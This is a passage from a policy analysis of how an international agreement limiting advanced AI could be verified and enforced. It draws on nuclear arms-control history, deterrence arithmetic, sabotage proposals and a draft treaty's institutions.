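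The CTBTO (2026), which monitors the test ban, replied that its stations had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart at the time in question. Its network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were too far below that level for the organisation to determine their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, detected a signal that could have come from an explosion or an earthquake, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. According to an American study that Liang cites, decoupling in rock reduces the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40, so a 300-tonne test could look like one of 8 to 15 tonnes. In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) lists three possibilities, which are that the test was too small for the network to detect, that the network's analysts missed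 it, or that it never happened.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows on-site inspections only after it enters into force, which still requires nine ratifications, including those of China and the United States. By not ratifying, the United States has helped to keep out the inspectors who could have checked its accusation that China conducted nuclear tests. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the two governments have been discussing the suspected tests in confidential talks.

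### How much certainty a response needs

How strong the evidence should be depends on the cost of a mistake in either direction. Let g be the probability that the accused state is guilty, H the harm from leaving a real violation alone, and C the harm from acting against an innocent state. Suppose, for simplicity, that acting against a guilty state prevents H and costs nothing else. Acting then does less expected harm than waiting if

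g × H > (1 − g) × C, which means g > C ÷ (C + H).

If missing a violation and making a false accusation would do equal harm, governments should act when guilt is more likely than not. If missing a violation would be 99 times worse, they should act when the probability of guilt is just over 1 per cent. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice-President Dick Cheney reasoned this way after the attacks of September 2001. He said that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain.

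Anyone who believes that superintelligence could kill everybody will make H very large, and the formula will then support drastic action on poor evidence. In the earlier example of screening data centres, about 2 of the 27 suspicious sites were illicit, so each had a 7 per cent chance of being illicit, which would be enough to justify bombing all 27 under a 1 per cent standard.

The standard of evidence should therefore vary with the response. Inspecting an innocent data centre does little harm, so a 7 per cent chance of a violation is ample reason to inspect, while an air strike needs much better evidence. If requesting an inspection does nearly as much diplomatic damage as formally accusing a state of cheating, as seems to have happened under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments lose the response that suits weak evidence.

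### When cheating does not pay

Wagman (2026, *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*) argues that perfect verification is impossible, so an AI agreement should make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences severe enough, that compliance is the rational choice. Wagman formerly ran Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, and investigators in that field also have to deter offences without being able to detect them all.

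A simple calculation makes the condition more exact. Let G be what a violator gains if it succeeds, L what it loses if it is caught, and p the chance that the others stop it in time. If compliance is worth zero, cheating is worth (1 − p) × G − p × L on average. Cheating does not pay if this is negative, which means

p > G ÷ (G + L).

| Gain from success (G) | Loss if caught (L) | Chance of being stopped must exceed |
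|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 99 | 1 | 99% |

Many ordinary laws work with low detection rates because the penalty is much larger than the gain. With a technology that could bring military dominance, the gain is much larger than the penalty. If a violator would gain 9 by succeeding and lose 1 by being stopped, for example, other states need more than a 90 per cent chance of stopping it in time to deter it. They have to detect the violation, agree to act and act effectively. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is only 73 per cent. Each step would need a chance of about 97 per cent to bring the total above 90.

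The parties could threaten a heavier penalty, but the threat deters only if the violator believes they would carry it out. All the quantities in the formula are the violator's own estimates, so an overconfident government may cheat even when the true odds are against it.

A violator is considerably easier to deter if it thinks its success might destroy it too. Suppose it values its own destruction at −100 and believes that a successful project has a 5 per cent chance of causing it. Its expected gain from success falls from 9 to 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 100, or 3.55, and the chance of being stopped needed to deter it falls from 90 to 78 per cent. If it puts the danger above 8.3 per cent, it expects to lose from success and has no reason to cheat, even if nobody is watching. Persuading governments of the danger could therefore do more to prevent cheating than building better sensors. But the governments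 most likely to cheat are those that think the danger is small, or that trust their own engineers to avoid it.

The formula also assumes that an honest state loses nothing by staying honest. Wagman argues that restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is also constrained. If a government fears that its rivals are cheating, and expects to lose an amount F by complying, the condition becomes

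p > (G + F) ÷ (G + L).

If a government would gain 9 by cheating undetected and lose 1 if caught, the chance of detection must be at least 90 per cent to deter it. If it also expects to lose 0.5 by complying, because it fears that others are cheating, the requirement rises to 95 per cent. If that expected loss reaches 1, no amount of detection deters it, because complying is as bad as getting caught. Inspectors who can show that the others are honest therefore help deterrence even if they never catch anyone.

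Managed continuation should reduce the gain from cheating, because a violator would get only a small lead over rivals who have much the same technology. If the gain were 3 instead of 9, a 75 per cent chance of being stopped would be enough to deter cheating. This advantage holds only if a small lead is worth little, and it has to be weighed against having less time to respond.

### How much time is left

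Breakout time is how long a violator needs from the first forbidden step to the finished weapon or system. Warning time is what remains after the others have detected the violation and decided on a response:

warning time = breakout time − time to detect − time to decide

The figures in the next table are illustrative.

| | Complete ban | Controlled development |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | 36 months | 6 months |
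| Time to detect | 18 months | 2 months |
| Time to decide on a response | 6 months | 6 months |
| Warning time | 12 months | None: the decision comes 2 months too late |

Under controlled development, inspectors are already at the laboratories and detect the violation 16 months sooner than under the ban, but the violator starts 30 months closer to its goal. Under the ban, the other parties have a year to make their response work.

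The other parties could also race to build the same technology. Under controlled development they are as close to it as the violator is, so if they start as soon as they detect the violation, they finish in month 8, two months after the violator. Under the ban they finish in month 54, a year and a half after the violator. Controlled development thus leaves the violator a much shorter monopoly, though Drexler thought even a day's lead might be fatal. If the technology is dangerous to its builders, a race is worse if several states finish it than if only one does.

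Deciding within six months is also fast by past standards. An exile group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, but the Security Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006, 52 months later. States can act faster if they agree on the response in advance. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran contained a "snapback" procedure that, once triggered, would restore the Security Council's sanctions after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China refused to recognise them.

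Wagman proposes something similar for AI. Governments would agree on warning signs, such as a sharp rise in the share of AI research done by AI systems alone, and on which development steps would slow or stop when those signs appeared. If this cut the time needed to decide from six months to one, controlled development would have three months of warning time and the ban would have 17.

The warning time under a ban shrinks if researchers find cheaper ways to train dangerous models. If breakout time falls from 36 to 24 months, the ban in the table leaves no warning time either.

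### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea's opponents had plenty of warning time but did not stop it from developing nuclear weapons. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon 45 months later, in October 2006. Although it had expelled the inspectors in December 2002, it restarted its reactor openly.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a member to leave with three months' notice. North Korea had given notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before it took effect, so in 2003 it claimed it needed to give only one more day's notice. The Security Council discussed the withdrawal that April but took no action. China, North Korea's main trading partner, preferred negotiation and feared that harsh pressure would cause the North Korean government to collapse.

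The United States had considered bombing the reactor in 1994, but military planners expected a war that could cause hundreds of thousands of casualties, many of them in South Korea. The United States settled for a freeze and promised North Korea fuel oil and two power reactors in return. When the dispute over uranium enrichment began in 2002, the United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea then abandoned the freeze. Withdrawing a benefit is an easy way to punish a violation, but it also removes the violator's reason to keep the rest of the agreement.

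The harshest sanctions on North Korea came in 2016 and 2017, a decade after its first nuclear test. According to a South Korean trade agency, the country's exports fell by more than 80 per cent in 2018. North Korea kept its weapons, and in 2024 a Russian veto ended the panel of experts monitoring the sanctions. Measured against the deterrence condition, other states had substantially raised North Korea's losses, but only after it had acquired the weapons.

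The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues tries to stop states from escaping its limits by withdrawing. A state must give 12 months' notice before it leaves. During that time, the treaty's governing body, the Executive Council, and its technical body may act to ensure that the state does not keep the capacity to build superintelligence, and the state has to cooperate. If it refuses, as North Korea did, the remaining members again have to choose between sanctions and force.

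### Iran before and after June 2025

The 2015 agreement with Iran was a form of managed continuation, and its designers chose the limits to give the warning time they wanted. It let Iran keep enriching uranium, but only to 3.67 per cent, and limited its centrifuges and stocks. Iran would then need about a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months before the agreement. Building the bomb itself would take longer. Sanctions had helped bring Iran to the negotiations, and the IAEA repeatedly confirmed that it was keeping to the limits. The United States nevertheless left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and by 2024 American officials thought it could produce the material for a bomb in a week or two.

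Diplomatic censure also backfired. The Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* reports that after the IAEA's Board criticised Iran in a November 2024 resolution, Iran announced that it would quadruple its monthly production of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade.

At the end of May 2025, the IAEA reported that Iran had violated its safeguards obligations. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, the agency found no evidence of a current secret nuclear programme. The agency's Board declared Iran in non-compliance on 12 June. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June.

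The strikes did serious damage. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials said enrichment had stopped because of the damage at Natanz and Fordow. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that in October 2026, after further attacks in a second war, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged plants.

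The strikes also ended most of the inspections. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025. The IAEA reported on 13 November 2026 that it still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent or of 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels. It was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion".

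IAEA inspectors have never seen an enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan. They planned to visit it on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. In September 2026 the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

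The bombing probably lengthened Iran's breakout time, because Iran would have to build or restore a plant to enrich the uranium further. But it also made a new plant harder to detect, and nobody can now say how much material Iran could feed into it. Public evidence is not enough to calculate whether the warning time is longer or shorter than in May 2025. That depends mainly on whether intelligence agencies can see what inspectors no longer can.

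Military action has twice followed IAEA findings, and Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks. Iran obstructed inspectors long before the attacks, so the accusation is partly an excuse. But other governments may also conclude that a critical report makes an attack more likely, which would give them a reason to keep inspectors out.

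Earlier air strikes had mixed results. After Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to a large secret enrichment effort, which inspectors discovered ten years later. Syria did not rebuild the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. Syria's project depended on a single building and on foreign help, while Iran has thousands of trained people and uranium that it can move.

### Cutting off supplies and trade

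Denying supplies can slow a project without requiring a judgement about anyone's intentions. Iran and North Korea obtained centrifuge technology from the Khan network and later learned to make much of the equipment themselves. Advanced AI chips are harder to copy than centrifuges, and the few companies that make them or the machines for producing them are mostly in countries friendly to the United States. But an embargo leaves the violator with the chips it already has, so it is useful against a project that will need new hardware for another two or three years but does almost nothing to stop a training run that will finish next week.

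A supplier must also be willing to lose the sales, because an embargo that changes with the government's commercial interests is a weak threat. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) describes how the Trump administration reopened the Chinese market to Nvidia's H200 chip in return for a 25 per cent charge, and capped shipments to China at half the volume of domestic sales. Nvidia's chief executive had estimated that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* reports that in November 2026 the administration tightened the rules on overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies.

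Chinese developers also depend on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies stopped under a mutual ban, a secret Chinese project would have less to learn from. This would give the United States some extra warning time, though existing models and papers would still be available.

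Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, propose using trade pressure to obtain an agreement in the first place. They argue that China will not accept a deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to encourage a mutual slowdown. Governments can tighten or relax trade restrictions by degrees and reverse them if an accusation proves false, but they cannot undo an air strike.

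China can respond to American trade pressure with its own. In the trade war of 2025, China retaliated so effectively that Trump backed down, according to GZERO Media. Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists restrictions on critical minerals, which American manufacturers need, among the barriers that the United States wanted trade talks to remove. China's ability to retaliate makes it harder for the United States to force it into an agreement through trade pressure. But once both countries had signed, that ability could help enforce the agreement, because each could punish the other for violations.

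Trade losses are probably too small to deter a state that expects a decisive advantage. China's exports to the United States were worth about 3 per cent of its economic output in 2024, and it could sell some of those goods elsewhere. In the deterrence condition, L would be modest and G very large. Trade pressure would be more convincing against lesser violations, such as refusing an inspection or hiding a small stock of chips. It would not change the unequal positions that Goldstein and Salib think China would reject, so the terms of the agreement would still have to change.

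### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argues that states can deter each other without a treaty. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and going as far as missile strikes on data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. The paper calls this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and considers it to already describe relations between the leading AI powers. To make it more stable, the paper suggests that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and make their projects more transparent.

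Critics, including the forecaster Peter Wildeford and several analysts at RAND, doubted that a government could tell how close its rival was to succeeding, choose the right moment to attack, or rely on the attack to stop the project for long. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable event, but a state threatened by a rival's project would have to attack first, based on its own estimate of the rival's progress, and might start a war between nuclear powers by mistake.

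Iran's experience supports the doubts that sabotage has lasting effects. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. In April 2021, days after an explosion there that Iran blamed on Israel, it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent for the first time. Sabotage can still be worthwhile if a delay of several months is long enough to negotiate or prepare. But a trained AI model is easier to copy than a centrifuge, so the saboteur has to strike before training ends or find every copy.

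Targets for sabotage are easier to find under managed continuation than under a ban, because the leading data centres are few, enormous and well known, while a forbidden cluster may be small and hidden. But under managed continuation the attacker has to decide when a lawful project has become intolerable, whereas a ban with a numerical limit at least defines what would justify a response.

### Article XII

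Scher and colleagues would bring such threats under a treaty. According to MIRI's summary of the draft, a dispute would begin with an inquiry, which the suspected state would have five days to answer. The treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, may then arbitrate. If it confirms a violation, it can order more monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend measures under Article XII.

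That article lets members act on "credible evidence" that a state or group is trying to develop superintelligence. They may restrict its trade, freeze assets, refuse visas, appeal to the Security Council and, in extreme cases, carry out targeted cyber or military attacks. They may use force only in an emergency or after exhausting the alternatives. An attacker must publicly explain its reasons, limit the harm to others and stop when the forbidden activity stops. The Council can review whether an attack was necessary, proportionate and aimed at the right target.

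The strikes on Iran in June 2025 would have been hard to justify under similar rules. The IAEA had reported no current weapons programme, and American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again two days after the first attack. Accusers would have less to prove under the AI draft, which presumes the purpose of any unauthorised training above its limits.

The arrangement is weakest against the two states that matter most, the United States and China. The Council acts by unanimous consent, and if that rule applies to disputes, either state could block a finding against itself. Negotiators faced the same problem in 1946, when they argued over the veto. Either state could still attack the other on its own reading of the evidence, as the invaders of Iraq did, but the other could respond with nuclear weapons. Military threats are more believable against a weaker state, but if that state never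 joined the treaty, the treaty cannot give others a legal right to bomb it. Under the United Nations Charter, they would still need the Security Council's authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence.

States could attach the same article to a licensing agreement, but deciding when to use it would be harder. Satellite images and chip records might establish within days that a state had an unregistered cluster. But to show that a licensed laboratory had used an unapproved method, inspectors would have to examine its code and argue with its engineers, and the laboratory might finish the model before they agreed.

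## Choosing an institution to run the regime

In early 1946 the American State Department asked a small group of consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, how the world could control atomic energy. They first tried to design an inspectorate, but gave up. Their answer, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, is still the fullest argument that control of a dangerous technology is easier to verify if the technology continues under the right owner than if states only promise not to make weapons with it.

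### The case for an international owner

The consultants concluded unanimously that outlawing the bomb would give no security if nations stayed free to run mines, reactors and enrichment plants, even with inspectors to catch cheats. Peaceful and military work follow the same course most of the way, so inspectors would constantly have to judge what the work was for. Inspecting a single gaseous diffusion plant for enriching uranium would also take an estimated 300 people, who would have to check employees as well as meters, and keep track of scientists and probably even students. The IAEA now has roughly that many inspectors for the whole world, though it also has remote cameras.

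The consultants worried even more about the human difficulties. They doubted that able scientists would want to spend their careers auditing, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Foreigners with special privileges would pry into industrial secrets and challenge the host's good faith every day. Each nation would still suspect the others, which would give it a reason to start a secret programme.

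The consultants therefore proposed to give the dangerous work to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, with staff from many countries. The authority would own the mines and dangerous plants, and license nations to run safer reactors on fuel it leased to them.

This would make violations much easier for an inspector to identify. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any national mine is a violation, even without evidence that the ore is going into bombs. The Acheson-Lilienthal report calls the opening of such a mine a "red light". A secret programme would need a mine, a refinery, a production plant and a weapons laboratory, each illegal in itself, and the consultants thought a state could not hide them all. They expected to need large-scale inspection only for raw materials. The Authority could also make its own operations easier to check. According to the report, it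 might leave a deposit in the ground because the output would be hard to audit, or choose one enrichment method over another because it was easier to control.

The last step of the argument was that the Authority would have to do research, including research on atomic explosives, to learn of new dangers first, because an inspector can't look for a method he has never heard of. Research would also attract better people. The Acheson-Lilienthal report compared a purely policing body to the squads that had enforced Prohibition in the United States, and its consultants hoped the Authority's recruitment would be more like that of the young airlines.

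The "red light" is a weaker argument for managed continuation than it first appears. A national mine would be suspicious because nations had given up mining, whether or not the Authority mined. The Authority's own work adds fuel, knowledge and good staff. The consultants considered banning the whole field, but they thought "an army of inspectors roaming the earth" would exhaust everyone and no police could suppress the desire to know. They also thought the benefits to medicine and industry were too large to lose.

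Later experience only partly supports the point about knowledge. The IAEA has never run an enrichment plant, yet its inspectors have recognised many. They missed Iraq's programme before 1991 mainly because they had no right to enter the buildings. Inspectors' ignorance is a more serious danger in AI, because a new training method can matter as much as a new building and the experts work for the companies under inspection.

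The plan would also have reduced warning time. The consultants wanted to spread the Authority's plants among the nations, so that if one nation seized those on its territory, others would have plants of their own to seize. The Acheson-Lilienthal report estimated that the nation that seized its plants would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war. But the American government estimated that June that a nation starting from nothing would need several years. International ownership would therefore have given every host country a faster route to bombs, and the plan relied on a seizure being too obvious to ignore.

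### The Baruch Plan

President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, kept the Authority and added punishments. The original plan had relied more on transparency and cooperation than on punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's account of the two. Baruch wanted fixed penalties for possessing a bomb or the material for one, seizing the Authority's plants, wilfully interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. He argued that the five permanent members of the Security Council should lose their veto over punishing violators, because "the bomb does not wait upon debate."

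Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point to two other changes. Baruch left more of the mining and refining to private industry, which would have made a mine a less reliable signal. He also wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, before the United States gave up anything comparable. The Americans could then have learned what they wanted and abandoned the process, which Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, complained at the time that the Soviet Union had only two cards, secrecy about its research and about its uranium, and that the Americans were asking to see both before deciding whether to play.

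Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with disarmament first. All states would renounce atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, each would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had atomic weapons at the time. The Soviet position later softened a little. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin approved a proposal in November for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. By the time of the vote, Gromyko had also accepted that inspectors could take routine decisions by majority.

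The Commission adopted the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that the veto over punishments was the only major disagreement left. But the plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and it had failed by early 1947.

The veto probably did not cause the plan to fail. Critics pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond, even by war, regardless of any vote. The Soviet Union had been running a crash programme to build a bomb since August 1945, and Gromyko wrote decades later that Stalin would certainly not have given it up. Meanwhile, the Americans kept making bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was overdetermined, so better drafting or clearer diplomacy would not have saved the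 plan. The plan's failure is therefore good evidence of how hard it is to get rivals to hand over a technology, but not of how well an international owner would work, because nobody has tried one on that scale.

The United Nations dissolved the Commission in 1952, and the IAEA began in 1957 with much weaker powers. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) concludes from this that a powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement.

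### What kinds of inspectors states have accepted

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a paper from a research event in April 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed 99 verified compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. They used a database maintained by the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. The paper distinguishes three kinds of inspectors: those whom the parties send to each other, those from an organisation that the treaty creates, and those borrowed from an existing organisation.

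Treaties between two states used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time and an organisation's inspectors 4.9 per cent of the time. Treaties among many states used an organisation's inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time. This is largely because mutual inspection needs far more arrangements as membership grows. Two states need two, one in each direction, but the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention would need 37,056 (193 × 192). An organisation's findings are also harder to dismiss as one rival's accusation against another.

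Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that organisations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other. But all ten clauses that forbid interference with satellites and other national technical means came from two-party treaties, as did all seven bans on concealment. A treaty on AI with many members would need similar clauses if states were to keep watching each other's power stations and chip shipments with their own equipment.

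The analysis counts what treaties provide for, not how often inspectors caught anyone breaking them. Several mechanisms can come from the same treaty, so the 99 mechanisms are not all independent cases. The precedent for a permanent inspectorate is also weaker than Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest by calling it strong, because organisations supplied the inspectors in slightly less than half of the multilateral cases.

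One proposal is a new organisation for AI with a three-layer inspection system. The first layer would continuously collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing. The second would send inspectors to the largest sites routinely, and to other sites when the data looked unusual or a member requested it. The third is a right of challenge, which a sufficiently unusual reading would trigger automatically, because governments have been unwilling to accuse a state with a powerful ally.

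Automatic triggers would also make false alarms less harmful. In the earlier screening example, about 25 of the 27 suspicious data centres were lawful. A government that accused all 27 owners would soon lose credibility, whereas an organisation could inspect all 27 under a standing rule without accusing anyone. The members would still have to agree on what counts as suspicious, and a state with something to hide could still refuse to let inspectors in.

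### Five designs compared

The table compares five designs by their best-known example. The Atomic Development Authority never existed, so its row describes what the consultants proposed.

| Design and example | Right of access | Staff | Who decides | Treatment of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate over national programmes: the chemical weapons organisation (OPCW) | Declared sites routinely, any site on challenge | About 100 inspectors | Council of 41 states, by two-thirds | Members may not sell them the most dangerous listed chemicals |
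| International owner: the Atomic Development Authority | Its own plants, licensed reactors, and surveys for ore in any country | Scientists and engineers from many nations | Its own managers, under a United Nations body | The plan assumed there would be none |
| Reciprocal inspection: the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles | One factory gate in each country around the clock, and short-notice visits to listed bases | Up to 30 inspectors at each gate | Each government for itself | The treaty does not cover them |
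| Coalition of suppliers: the Nuclear Suppliers Group | None of its own | No inspectors | 48 governments, by consensus | Nuclear sales only under IAEA safeguards, with exceptions |
| Treaty without inspectors: the Biological Weapons Convention | None | A support unit of a few people | Members by consensus, with complaints to the Security Council | Members may not help anyone acquire the weapons |

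An AI inspectorate would find it unusually hard to recruit good staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. Three hundred inspectors would cost $150 million to $900 million a year on industry pay, compared with $24 million to $39 million on inspectors' current pay. Large governments could easily afford this, but international organisations have fixed pay scales, and their members would have to agree to exceed them. The OPCW also loses experienced people because it generally limits their service to seven years. With the same limit, an AI inspectorate would regularly send people with detailed knowledge of every company's laboratories back to the job market.

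Inspectors can also leak secrets on purpose. In 1999 American newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the work of United Nations inspectors in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. This confirmed what Iraq had been saying and gave states that later came under suspicion a precedent to cite. Conversely, a member state can weaken an inspectorate by delaying visas, withholding its contribution, or organising enough votes to keep an ally's case off the agenda.

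International owners have to share knowledge to operate, so they are the most exposed to theft. In the early 1970s, A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the enrichment company founded by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. He copied centrifuge designs that Pakistan used for its bomb and that his network later sold abroad. Urenco's founders were allies who trusted each other's security checks. A laboratory shared by rival states would start with less trust and hire from more countries. An international owner could also abuse its monopoly, since no other organisation would have the expertise to check its claims or the plants to compete with it.

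Reciprocal inspection has a better record among rivals. From 1988 to 2001, American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and monitored what left it. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. Rivals can also develop their inspection instruments together. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists tested ways of measuring underground nuclear explosions at each other's sites.

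Under a two-party treaty, the inspectors work for the rival government, so the host should assume that they will report anything interesting they see. That is tolerable at a factory gate, where they see only crates and trucks, but much less so inside an AI laboratory. A two-party treaty also leaves other states free to build what it bans. China built up the missiles that the 1987 treaty denied to the United States and Russia, and American officials cited this, in addition to a Russian violation, as a reason for leaving the treaty in 2019. With no neutral body to rule on disputes, either party can also invent a violation when it wants to leave.

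A coalition of suppliers doesn't need permission to enter other states' facilities, because it controls what it sells. This design suits AI well because a handful of governments could deny chips to the rest of the world. According to MIRI, American companies design most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and three Korean and American companies dominate advanced memory.

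A coalition of suppliers has few secrets of its own to lose, but its customers may resell what they buy, as the smuggling of chips into China has shown. It is also the easiest design to abuse for commercial or political gain. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began after India used imported technology for its 1974 nuclear test. In 2008 the group, under American pressure, exempted India from its rule that customers must accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. The exemption may have been sensible diplomacy, but it showed other states that the group's rule depended on which country wanted to buy.

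A treaty without inspectors appeals to states largely because it costs almost nothing and exposes no secrets. But it cannot clear an innocent state, and anyone can use it to make accusations that nobody can check. Such a treaty suits weapons that states don't much want, though the 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal report called it "unrealistic" to rely on a simple agreement like this for atomic weapons.

### A coalition led by the United States and China

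Scher and colleagues' 2025 draft treaty combines an inspectorate with control of supply. A Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, would run verification and keep the limits on AI training and research up to date. An Executive Council would supervise this body and could recall the Director-General. Council members would pay the regular budget and decide each member's share. The treaty would centralise only what the parties cannot do separately, leaving each government to gather its own chips into registered clusters.

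The technical body must be able to act quickly. If waiting would be dangerous, it can immediately change the compute thresholds, the permitted size of an unregistered cluster or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lasts for 30 days unless the Council objects. The body could also send inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours.

The Council's veto limits this speed. Any member can overturn a decision of the technical body, so a larger Council is more likely to block one. If each member independently had a 90 per cent chance of accepting a given decision, the decision would stand about 59 per cent of the time with five members and about 35 per cent of the time with ten.

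| Members with a veto | Chance that the decision stands |
|---|---|
| 2 | 81% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |

A Council made up of only the United States and China would act more readily than one with ten members, but every other country would have to follow rules those two wrote. The draft lets the Council invite other parties to its deliberations, and Scher and colleagues deliberately leave open who would eventually join it. An alternative is the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it. The United States and China are both unlikely to accept that rule for their own laboratories.

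Smaller countries might reasonably suspect that two powers with the world's best AI had agreed to keep everyone else behind. In response, MIRI proposes giving countries that join technical help and access to supervised computing for useful applications, while richer members would pay a share of the costs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered a comparable bargain to states that renounced nuclear weapons, many of which complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their side.

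The most common objection is that states outside the agreement would carry on. MIRI concedes that a pause without worldwide coverage cannot entirely remove the danger, and that one reckless project could undo everyone else's restraint. It replies that outsiders would lack the chips. The coalition would refuse to sell them chips or chipmaking equipment, their existing hardware would wear out, and members' citizens could not legally help with their research. The coalition would also ban imports of their AI services and could ultimately attack a project under Article XII.

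This is a good answer for most countries, but it depends on China joining the coalition. If China joined, no outsider could make leading chips for many years. Otherwise, the strongest outsider would be China, which has its own chip industry. The answer also weakens over time, because better methods let a project do more with the chips it already has. MIRI thinks a state with little computing power would need many years to overcome the coalition's advantage through such methods. It offers the sanctions on North Korea as a model for dealing with outsiders, but this is a questionable model because North Korea acquired nuclear weapons.

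The consultants of 1946 would also have objected that the technical body is largely a policing organisation, because they thought such bodies attract the wrong people and fall behind. The draft would pay former AI developers to do safer research, and some of them could presumably advise the inspectors. But their knowledge would stay current only as long as the methods they knew remained the dangerous ones. In the July 2026 version, Scher and colleagues judge that the draft would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now. They acknowledge that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist.

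### A joint project to build the technology

Other writers want states to develop advanced AI together. The philosopher William MacAskill's current proposal, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is for a small group of democracies to found a project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. They would have votes in proportion to their shares of the project's equity. MacAskill is tentative about the details and presents the work as unfinished. In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he argues that most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, and from preventing the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. A monopoly would also allow the project to slow down,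 since no competitor could overtake it.

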